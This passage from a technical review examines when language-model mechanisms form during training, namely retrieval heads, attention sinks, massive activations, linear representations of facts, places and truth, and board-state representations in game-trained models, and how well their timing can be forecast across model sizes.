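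Other models also have retrieval heads early in training. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found an average of four or five in models with 0.6 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens. Training on another 8 billion tokens of long documents raised the average to between six and seven, and all the original heads kept their role. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), 24 of the top 30 retrieval heads were the same after the first 20 billion tokens of long-context training, and the list changed even less after that. Long-context training seems mainly to strengthen existing heads.

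The number of retrieval heads is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) tracked a model whose count rose from 10 to 13 or 14 early in long-context training and then levelled off, while its performance on long documents kept improving. Even a correct forecast of when the count would level off would have been too early as a forecast of when performance would stop improving.

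### Attention sinks in three models of similar size

An attention sink is a head that gives much of its attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Even a head with nothing useful to attend to must put its attention weight somewhere. By the end of training, sinks made up 58 to 81 per cent of the heads in the three models that Xu compared.

Two of these, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers trained on different text. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of the 64 expert networks in each layer. It has 7 billion parameters, but only about 1 billion are active for each token. According to Xu, it was trained on the same text collection as OLMo 1B.

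Xu gives the first sampled checkpoint at which each model had passed a milestone. Those checkpoints are far apart, so the table below gives the interval, in billions of tokens, in which the model could have passed the milestone.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 1.1–6.3 | 10–23 | by 20 |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 1.1–6.3 | 117–264 | 20–41 |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 80–300 | 117–264 | 104–419 |

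Sinks clearly start to form at different points in different models. OLMo 1B reached 10 per cent at least 18 times later than Pythia 1B, although the two have about the same number of parameters. The training text, architecture or training settings may be responsible. OLMo 1B and OLMoE also differ, so the text cannot be the only cause.

The three models could, however, have reached the 50 per cent milestone after the same number of tokens, since all three intervals include the stretch from 117 to 264 billion. Xu emphasizes that the share of sinks rose gradually in Pythia 1B and OLMoE but abruptly in OLMo 1B, where it went from 7 to 70 per cent between two sampled checkpoints. But those checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so the rise may have been gradual there too. Measuring a few of the OLMo checkpoints in between could show whether it was.

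Xu also concludes that sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in the two OLMo-family models, but the gap depends on what share of heads must have sinks before they count as formed. In OLMoE, the gap is about 20-fold at a threshold of 50 per cent but could be as little as twofold at 10 per cent. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is also too late to date its induction heads.

The location of sinks was more consistent than their timing. None of the three models had a sink in its first two layers at any sampled checkpoint. Sinks first appeared in the middle or later layers, and heads that became sinks remained sinks. A forecaster could reasonably predict the same pattern in another model of this size and, with less confidence, in a much larger one.

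### Massive activations: a good fit, but a poor forecast of timing

Massive activations offer a separate test because they are neither heads nor circuits. They are single numbers in the residual stream, usually defined as those with an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median in their layer. They change little from one text to another, often occur at the first token, and help direct attention to it.

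In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked massive activations in nine Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The smallest models never reach the usual thresholds for massive activations, so they measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in each layer. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest.

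They fitted the ratio in each layer with

f(t) = A e^(−λx) ln x + K, where x = γt + t₀

and t is the training step. The logarithm makes the curve rise, and the exponential eventually brings it back down towards K. The average R² over 188 layers was 0.984. By model, it was 0.93 for the smallest, 0.97 for those with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and at least 0.98 for the other six. By layer, most values were close to 0.99, and the researchers report none below about 0.93.

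This shows that the curves are smooth and similar in shape, but it is not a forecast, because each fit has five free parameters and uses data from the whole training run. Forecasting requires knowing the parameters before training, so Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tried to predict them from the architecture alone. They compared five learning methods, using features such as the layer's relative depth and the number of heads per unit of model width.

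| Parameter | What it controls | Best R² on test layers |
|---|---|---|
| K | The level at which the curve finally settles | 0.85 |
| λ | How soon the rise gives way to decline | 0.66 |
| A | The height of the curve | 0.48 |
| t₀ | The offset in time | 0.45 |
| γ | The time scale | 0.06 |

The worst result is for γ, the parameter that matters most for timing. The curve peaks at step (x − t₀)/γ, where x ln x = 1/λ. If λ = 0.1 and t₀ = 1, then x is about 5.73 and the peak comes at step 4.73/γ. That is about step 9,500 if γ is 0.0005, and about step 19,000 if γ is half as large. With an R² of 0.06, knowing the architecture barely helps to tell which of these is right.

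The better scores should also be read with caution. The test set was a fifth of the 188 layers, which come from only nine models, so most test layers probably had neighbours from the same model in the training data. Predicting the layers of a new model size would be harder. The table also shows only the best of five methods for each parameter, chosen by their scores on the same test layers. In the middle layers, the ratio was still rising when training ended, so K estimates a level those layers had not yet reached.

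### Which dates carry over from one size to another?

Some mechanisms formed at similar token counts in models of several sizes, while others did not. Researchers have dated a third group in only one run of each model, without comparing sizes.

| Mechanism | Sizes compared | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar across sizes** | | |
| Previous-token heads | Pythia, 160M and 410M | About 1 to 2 billion tokens |
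| Successor heads | Pythia, up to 2.8B | Soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Name-mover heads | Pythia, up to 2.8B | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
| Copy-suppression heads | Pythia, up to 2.8B | Same period, at varying speeds |
| **Not similar** | | |
| Peaks in massive activations | Pythia, 14M to 12B | Before 126 billion tokens in some layers, not reached by 300 billion in others |
| **One run only** | | |
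| Growth in retrieval heads | OLMo 2, 7B | After about 2 trillion tokens |
| Attention sinks | Three models, one size class | Begin anywhere from 1 to 264 billion tokens |

Induction heads belong in the first group and have the most evidence of any mechanism. The two largest Pythia models learned indirect object identification slowly, but this result does not fit any group because it concerns an ability, and nobody has measured when the heads behind it formed. If the name-mover heads in these two models also formed late, the agreement across sizes would end somewhere between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

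The mechanisms in the first group all formed early and come from a single model family, in which every size was trained on the same text with the same batch size. Those with irregular dates mostly develop later or were studied in other families. Either the timing or the model family could explain the contrast. Measuring when name-mover heads form in several sizes of another family would help separate these explanations, if its checkpoints begin before 2 billion tokens. For retrieval heads, the equivalent test is to run Bayram's detector on another size of OLMo 2 and see whether the count rises again at 2 trillion tokens.

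## When do language models form linear representations of facts, places and truth?

The best evidence about facts is that, in the three models studied so far, a type of fact such as "the capital of a country" reliably had a linear representation once the names involved had appeared together often enough in the training text. Developers can count such pairs before training starts, so they can forecast when in training the representation will form. There is no comparable rule for places, times or truth, because most studies of those examined finished models or followed only one model through training.

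### One linear map for a whole relation

A linear relational embedding is a stricter test than an ordinary linear probe, because one linear map must take every subject of a relation to its object, such as every country to its capital.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation vector at the end of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the vector in the last layer from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. The embedding replaces them all with

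o ≈ βWs + b

To find W, researchers measure how much each number in o changes when they slightly change each number in s, then average the results over eight examples of the relation. The vector b is the average difference between o and Ws, and β corrects W because it usually underestimates how much o changes with s.

Researchers then score the map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the model give the same next token. Causality is the share of cases in which the map can be used to change the model's answer. For example, researchers run the map backwards to find the change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", make that change, and check whether the model predicts "guitar". *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on causality because early checkpoints often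 give the same answer for every subject, so even a useless map can score high on faithfulness.

### How often a model has to see a pair

Merullo's team started with 25 relations, including a company's headquarters and a person's mother. They dropped one from the analysis because 74 per cent of its answers were "Antarctica". They fitted a separate map for each relation in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They also tested the finished version of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

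The researchers reconstructed the OLMo models' training batches and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same sequence. The causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects.

Merullo and colleagues found that mean causality was over 0.9 for relations whose average co-occurrence count was above about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made little difference when in training a relation reached this threshold. Relations that had already passed it at 41 billion tokens had high causality at that checkpoint, even though the model was still poor at most other things.

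Co-occurrence counts predict linear representations less well outside factual relations. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation in OLMo-7B was 0.42. The phrase "researching history" may rarely appear near "historian", even in text that makes the connection clear, so co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often a model encounters such a relation.

### From a count to a date

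If the pairs in a relation appear at a steady rate, the forecast is a single division:

formation point = threshold ÷ co-occurrences per billion tokens

If the pairs co-occur on average 5 times per billion tokens, the relation should form near 200 billion tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and near 800 billion in the 1-billion-parameter model. It would first appear in the researchers' checkpoints at 209 and 838 billion tokens, respectively. The next table repeats the calculation for two other invented rates.

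| Co-occurrences per billion tokens | OLMo-7B (billion tokens) | OLMo-1B (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

In the larger model, the relation would form before the first checkpoint at the highest rate and only at the last checkpoint at the lowest. At the lowest rate, the smaller model's training would end long before the relation formed. If a developer plans to save encyclopedias for the end of training, the rate would not be steady, so they should count pairs in the planned order of the data.

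These dates are better read as the latest times by which linear representations should form. Merullo and colleagues found that they form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, so some form earlier than the division implies. The average can also hide large differences between pairs. If one pair in a relation co-occurs 10,000 times and the other nine never do, the average is 1,000, but there is little reason to expect a map that works for all ten.

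The thresholds come from the same relations they describe and have not been tested on new ones. In the closest test, which ran in the opposite direction, Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate frequencies from the quality of the linear maps, then applied it to relations it had not seen. Its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten about 70 per cent of the time, but for subject-object pairs it did little better than guessing the average. The threshold may therefore hold for a relation as a whole but be of little use for predicting when the representation of a single fact will form.

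### Does a larger model need fewer examples?

The threshold in OLMo-7B is a quarter of the threshold in OLMo-1B. A power law through those two points would make the threshold proportional to N^−0.71, where N is the number of parameters, and would predict a value of about 190 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

This extrapolation is unsafe because GPT-J, which is nearly as large as OLMo-7B, has a threshold twice as high. Something besides size must matter, perhaps the training text or how Merullo and colleagues counted. They did not have GPT-J's training batches, so they counted pairs in whole documents, which gives slightly higher numbers. If a similar twofold error affected the comparison between the OLMo models, the predicted threshold for a 70-billion-parameter model could be anywhere from 85 to 440. The researchers write that they cannot draw conclusions about size from three models.

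The Pythia suite would allow a better test of the effect of model size, but its training runs are only 300 billion tokens long. In a run of that length, a relation would need at least 3.3 co-occurrences per billion tokens to reach a threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences, and 13 per billion to reach 4,000.

### Is frequency the cause?

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because they could not afford to retrain the models with different counts. A later study, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for caution. It examined 28 relations in the fully trained OLMo-3-7B and found that co-occurrence had a correlation of only 0.46 with faithfulness, compared with 0.57 for the frequency of the object.

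The best predictor of faithfulness came from prompts that didn't mention the relation, such as "France is known for". The researchers used a linear approximation on these prompts to read which words the model was likely to produce about each subject, then checked how highly its eventual answer to the relation's question ranked among those words. This score had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The map for capitals matched the model's answers 87.5 per cent of the time, but the one for people's fathers did so only 7.5 per cent of the time, perhaps because few people are known for their father.

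This does not refute the thresholds. Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, used a rank correlation, and included no early checkpoints, and any of these choices could weaken the link with frequency. For forecasting, a frequency count is also more useful than their score, which requires a trained model, because the count can be computed from the data alone.

Controlled experiments on a related task support a causal role for training data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that changing the data changed which of three learning phases appeared, and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. But a running total of co-occurrences cannot fully explain which facts a model knows, since models also forget facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks learning and forgetting over intervals of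 20,000 steps, and reports that learning peaked between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for facts about religion and between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for facts about countries.

Forecasting when the linear map forms is also different from forecasting when the model can answer correctly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although the causality score for that relation was only 44 per cent and its pairs co-occurred about 21 times on average. But for foods and their countries of origin, one checkpoint had a causality score of 65 per cent and an accuracy of 42 per cent. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also finds structure before accuracy for facts stated in the prompt, which models organize by order of mention. At 17 billion tokens, OLMo 2 7B picked the right answer out of four 24.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance, but templates based on order of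 mention already explained 29 per cent of the variance.

### Places and times

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, artworks and news headlines. They tested the final versions, but no earlier checkpoints, of six Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three Llama 2 models from 7 to 70 billion.

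Larger models generally had more accurate representations, with no obvious size at which the information appeared. The Llama models did much better than the Pythia models, even when both had about 7 billion parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. If so, accuracy depends on how long a model trains as well as on its size, and comparing finished models cannot separate the two effects.

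The Llama results allow a rough forecast of how strong the representations are in the largest model. The last column of this table extends a straight line through the scores of the two smaller models, with model size on a logarithmic scale. The scores are R² on held-out names.

| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B | Straight-line forecast for 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.937 |
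| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.286 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.865 |

The forecast is too high for headlines and too low for New York places, most of which are obscure. Two points are too few to fit a curve, and a straight line would eventually exceed 1. Still, the errors show that even a smooth trend can be hard to extend.

It is also unclear exactly what the probes found. A model might store only which country a place is in, leaving the probe to learn where the countries are. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probe's training data, the probe's error on places in that country rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the 70-billion-parameter model, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong position. They suggested using checkpoints to test whether a model suddenly assembles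 separate facts about location into a map, but did not try it.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for why such maps form. How often two place names appear together tends to depend on the distance between the places, and names of times behave similarly. In word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word, this pattern is enough to produce vectors from which a linear probe can read coordinates. The paper's predictions also held in a range of larger models. As with factual relations, developers could measure the relevant quantity, here co-occurrence, in the text before training.

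Language models can also represent spatial relations between objects described in the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly, and adding a relation's direction to the activations steered the model's answers. They also tested whether the direction for "above and left" was the sum of those for "above" and "left". The two were about 66 degrees apart in the full activation space, but only about 1 degree apart after the researchers reduced the activations to a few main dimensions. The directions therefore add up only within a small part of the activation space. The study measured one fully trained model, so it doesn't show when these representations form or how model size affects them.

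### Features across Pythia's checkpoints and sizes

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) followed the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model through 25 checkpoints, but they compared ten model sizes only at the end of training. Their results therefore cannot show whether a feature forms at the same token count in a small model as in a large one.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder for a single checkpoint. Each of its 512 features corresponded to a direction in the activations, and only one could be active at a time. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers matched the labels to school subjects such as physics and history.

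In the 12-billion-parameter model, fewer than 3 per cent of the features were active during the first 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens). More had become active by 10 billion tokens, but the active share fell 32 percentage points between 42 and 63 billion. It then rose 56 points by 84 billion tokens and ended above 99 per cent. Features for physics and mathematics appeared early, while those for history and biology appeared only after about 21 billion tokens.

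The jump is even sharper across model sizes. Fewer than 5 per cent of the features were active in models below 200 million parameters, compared with about 95 per cent at 410 million. Sawmya and colleagues interpret the jump as the point where a model has enough capacity to store these concepts.

Both jumps could come partly from the method. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the finished 12-billion-parameter model, so a feature counts as active in a smaller model or earlier checkpoint only if it points in a matching direction there. An early checkpoint might represent physics well in a different direction. To compare sizes, the researchers rotated each smaller model's activations to line up with the largest model's. By one of their two measures, this alignment was poor in the smallest models and improved sharply from 410 million parameters onward, which is also where the features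 appeared. History had only three matching features, so its curve was almost bound to move in large steps.

Training a new autoencoder for each model would avoid applying one model's directions to another, but researchers would then have to match features across models. Bayazit and colleagues use crosscoders to match features across checkpoints of a single model. They found that some features change in strength after they form. A feature for line breaks in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had 52 per cent of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 3 per cent at 4 billion and 45 per cent at 286 billion.

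### Why would a model represent truth?

A probe can separate true statements from false ones in many trained models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B perfectly separated true statements about animals from false ones, but they scored close to chance when the model had random weights. The distinction must therefore form during training, although training doesn't label statements as true or false.

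*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models form a linear representation of truth because false statements cluster together. A page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. In 2,913 news articles, about 2.1 per cent of the events that annotators had labelled with certainty had not happened. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next.

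To study this, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. Knowing which kind of sequence it is reduces the loss on the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

when there are many possible attributes. The saving is 0.69 if half the sequences are true, 0.056 if 99 per cent are, and 0.008 if 99.9 per cent are.

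With ρ at 0.99 and 512 subjects, training had two phases. The model memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches, and at first predicted them even after a false statement. A linear probe suddenly became able to distinguish true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized answer when it followed a false statement.

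The order makes sense because the truth code depends on the memorized facts. In a simplified version of the model, the layer adds the attribute it expects for the first subject and subtracts the one it sees. It does the same in reverse for the subject. These four terms cancel if the statement is true and all remain if it is false. If each term has length 1, their combined squared length is 0 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. The model then rescales the whole vector to a standard length, which magnifies the rest of it more when the statement is true. This makes true and false statements linearly separable, and makes the next prediction more confident after a true one.

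The linear representation of truth formed later when a higher share of statements were true, as expected, because it then reduces the loss only slightly. It still formed when 99.9 per cent of sequences were true, but not when all of them were. Ravfogel and colleagues leave a formula for the delay to future work, so their theory predicts the order of events and the direction in which the timing shifts, but not when the representation will form.

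### Truth in a real training run

The researchers looked for the same two phases in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They gave it several factual statements, with either true or false statements before the last one. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, and how well a linear probe could tell whether the earlier statements were true. The probe's score is an AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

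The last two columns below express each measure as a share of its final level, counting the probe's score from 0.5.

| Billion tokens | Facts recalled | Probe AUC | Share of final recall | Share of final probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1% | 0.47 | 1% | None |
| 6.3 | 24% | 0.59 | 28% | 26% |
| 10.5 | 44% | 0.65 | 50% | 45% |
| 21 | 55% | 0.67 | 63% | 50% |
| 42 | 66% | 0.75 | 75% | 77% |
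| 126 | 77% | 0.80 | 88% | 91% |
| 300 | 88% | 0.83 | 100% | 100% |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases, because the effect of false context on the model's uncertainty kept growing after recall had levelled off. They acknowledge that the change was gradual and that the probe improved before memorization was complete. In the last two columns, recall and the truth code rose almost together, which suggests an even weaker resemblance. Rescaling creates the truth code in the small model, but the researchers found no sign that it does so in Pythia.

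The two phases could still exist for individual facts. New facts appear throughout a real model's training, and common ones probably reach any given number of repetitions long before rare ones. Averaging over thousands of jumps at different times would produce a smooth curve. Researchers could test this by grouping facts by frequency and measuring when the model memorizes each group and when the truth code for that group forms.

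### One direction, or several?

A forecast of when a model will represent truth linearly also has to specify how general the representation should be. A probe trained on statements about cities may fail on statements about chemistry if the model represents truth differently in each. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies how the directions that represent a feature in different contexts line up during training. For example, it compares the direction from circle to square among red objects with the direction from circle to square among blue ones. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if a single direction works for both colours.

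For a simple linear network, they derive the value at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x measures how much the effect of shape depends on colour in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape itself, and ν_y does the same for the targets. If both are 0.25, the final alignment is 0.6. If either is 0, the final alignment is perfect. Yang and colleagues also solve for the alignment throughout training and show that it can rise and then fall. As with the theory of sparse attention, predicting exactly when a linear representation forms requires quantities that nobody has measured for a language model's training text.

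Real models can also switch repeatedly during training between following what is true and following what merely sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this with prompts containing examples that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested the models on surprising truths, such as a day on Mercury being longer than its year, and on common misconceptions. A rule that dates formation by the first checkpoint above a threshold would record only the first switch towards truth, even if the model later switched back.

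## What do models trained on games and simple generated data show?

When a model is trained on a board game or an artificial language, researchers can compute the true state of the world after every token and score the model's representation against it. They cannot do this for ordinary text, because nobody can list everything a model should represent at each word. Studies using games and artificial languages show that models can develop accurate representations of a world they are never shown directly. However, most of these studies probed models only after training, and the most detailed record of such a representation during training comes from models of a single size.

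### How a change of labels revealed the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The model had eight layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million parameters.

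The finished model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a second model did almost as well after training only on games that used three of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained model. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, so the researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

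Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same weights by changing the probes' labels. The rules are the same for both players, so legal moves depend on whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not on its colour. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent. The black-and-white probes had failed because the direction that represents black on one turn represents white on the next.

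A researcher who tracked the black-and-white probes during training would have seen their accuracy rise from about 73 to 80 per cent, and might have reported that no linear representation formed. A forecast based on those scores would have wrongly predicted that none would form in larger models. Researchers therefore need some evidence that their probes test for the encoding the model uses before they forecast that a mechanism will be absent.

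The new labels also worked on much smaller models. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with one to eight layers. A probe on the first layer was about equally accurate whether the model had one, four or eight layers. But editing the board representation changed the predicted moves to match in a four-layer model with one attention head per layer, and not in one-layer models. So a model can be large enough for a probe to read the board but too small to use it.

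Average accuracy over the whole board can hide differences between squares. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that an Othello model represented squares less accurately if they didn't affect which moves were legal next. When they retraced the training run, they found that the representation of these squares came from predictions later in the game and from weights that the model shares across positions, with no clear contribution from predicting the next move directly. The two kinds of square could therefore reach a given accuracy at different times, so anyone measuring when the board representation forms should score them separately.

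### Do larger models represent the board better?

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained two models on 16 million chess games between people. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.1 per cent accuracy in the model with 25 million parameters and 99.6 per cent in the one with 50 million. Probes on untrained models scored about 75 per cent. Accuracy in the smaller model was already so high that a larger model could improve on it only slightly.

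The larger model took more layers to compute the board state. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model, while the larger one did not reach a similar accuracy until layer 12 of 16, which is also three-quarters of the way through. A forecaster could use this proportion to guess where to look in a deeper model, though two models are very little evidence that it holds generally.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Models without prior language training chose illegal moves 36 to 74 per cent of the time after training on 2,000 random games, and 24 to 38 per cent of the time after 20,000. After training on the full set of more than 20 million games, every model chose illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Larger versions of the same model made fewer errors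 when trained on 20,000 games, so size seems to help most when data is scarce. Comparisons between different models are less clear because, for two of the largest, the researchers trained only small added modules and left the other weights fixed.

Yuan and Søgaard fitted a map from one model's activations to another's, rather than using probes, and measured how closely the mapped activations matched. The similarity scores ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, which suggests that models of different sizes and designs learn related representations. But the models compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still made many illegal moves on the random games, so models can have similar representations that are all incomplete.

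None of these studies shows when a board representation forms, or whether it forms at the same point in large and small models. The comparison of different amounts of data comes closest, but a model trained on 20,000 games is not equivalent to a checkpoint taken after 20,000 games of a longer run, because the learning rate and the number of passes through the data can differ.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

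The best evidence about timing comes from an even simpler setting, a hidden Markov process. This is a random process that emits tokens an observer can see, while its internal state stays hidden. Farrugia-Roberts used one called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. State 1 favours A, state 2 favours B and state 3 favours C. The process then emits the favoured token with probability 0.85 or either of the other two with probability 0.075 each.

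The best possible predictor keeps track of the probability of each state, given the tokens so far. These three probabilities are called the belief state. After a new token x, the probability of state j becomes

b′_j = e_j(x) × Σ b_i P_ij / Z

where b_i is the previous probability of state i, P_ij is the chance of moving from state i to state j, e_j(x) is the chance that state j emits x, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to one.

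Before the first token, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The state may change before the second token, so the probabilities shift to (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). If the second token is B, we multiply these by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 and rescale them, which gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A still makes state 1 more likely than state 3.

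Because the three probabilities sum to one, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences. A linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences and refitted the map, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the pattern did not come from the fitting method. At the few checkpoints they examined, the fractal became clearer during training.

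### A smooth improvement that later reversed

Farrugia-Roberts measured continuously during training rather than at those few checkpoints. The study trained 16 small transformers with the same architecture as the earlier model for 10 million steps, ten times as long. It tracked the probe's mean squared error in recovering the belief states and the model's excess loss, which is its loss minus that of a perfect predictor on the same 1,024 test sequences.

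Both measures fell roughly as power laws, which appear as straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. Each curve seemed to have several stretches with different slopes, so Farrugia-Roberts claims only that the improvement was smooth and roughly followed a power law for about the first 30 million steps. The excess loss sometimes fell below zero, which can happen by chance on a fixed set of test sequences and makes the last part of that curve hard to interpret.

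With a curve like this, the formation point depends heavily on the threshold. If the error falls in proportion to n^(−E), where n is the number of steps, halving the threshold multiplies the number of steps to formation by 2^(1/E). If E is 0.5, formation takes four times as many steps.

In the one run of 100 million steps, the probe error began to rise around step 50 million and then appeared to level off. The error should have kept falling if the model's activations had been steadily approaching an exact encoding of the belief states.

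### An equation for the dip and the plateau

A transformer of limited size cannot compute these belief states exactly. Farrugia-Roberts therefore suggests that training leads to an endpoint near the exact beliefs but not identical to them. Let γ(n) be the relevant activations after n steps, α their endpoint, and β the activations that would encode the beliefs exactly. Suppose the squared distance to the endpoint follows a power law:

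‖γ(n) − α‖² = A n^(−E)

If β = α + δ, where δ is a fixed gap, the squared error relative to the exact beliefs is

‖γ(n) − β‖² = A n^(−E) − 2(γ(n) − α) · δ + ‖δ‖²

Early in training, the first term is much larger than the others, so the error looks like a power law. By the end, only the last term remains, and the error levels off at ‖δ‖². In between, the middle term can make the error dip. This happens if the activations approach their endpoint from the side where the exact beliefs lie, because they then pass close to those beliefs before moving away.

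As an invented example, suppose the gap has length 1 and the cosine of the angle between γ(n) − α and δ stays at 0.8. If r is the remaining distance to the endpoint, the error is r² − 1.6r + 1. Suppose also that r² is 100 after 1,000 steps and falls in proportion to 1/n.

| Training steps | Power law alone (r²) | Error relative to exact beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.40 |
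| 156,000 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 400,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.85 |

At 1,000 steps, the error is close to the power law, so a forecaster would have little reason to expect a departure from it. Extending the power law to 10 million steps would give a forecast of the error that is 85 times too low. The representation would also meet a threshold of 0.5 by 100,000 steps but later fail it, so a correct forecast of the first crossing could still be misleading about the finished model.

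Farrugia-Roberts worked out the equation after seeing the error turn upwards but before it levelled off, so this was a real forecast, though only of the curve's general shape and for a single run. When Farrugia-Roberts assumed a constant angle, as in the example above, and fitted the other constants, the equation didn't match the measurements. The activations may not approach their endpoint as a strict power law.

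### What would a forecast across model sizes require?

The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that larger models may form more accurate representations. If so, they would have a smaller gap δ, and their errors would level off at a lower value and perhaps later. If A, E and δ followed a regular pattern across model sizes, researchers could estimate them for a larger model before training it.

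Each run would have to be long enough to show the plateau. Training for 10 million steps took about 3.7 hours on one small computing device, so 100 million steps would take about 37 hours. Training six model sizes with five random seeds each would take about 1,100 device-hours if every model were as small as the original, but the larger models would take longer. Many research groups have access to that much compute.

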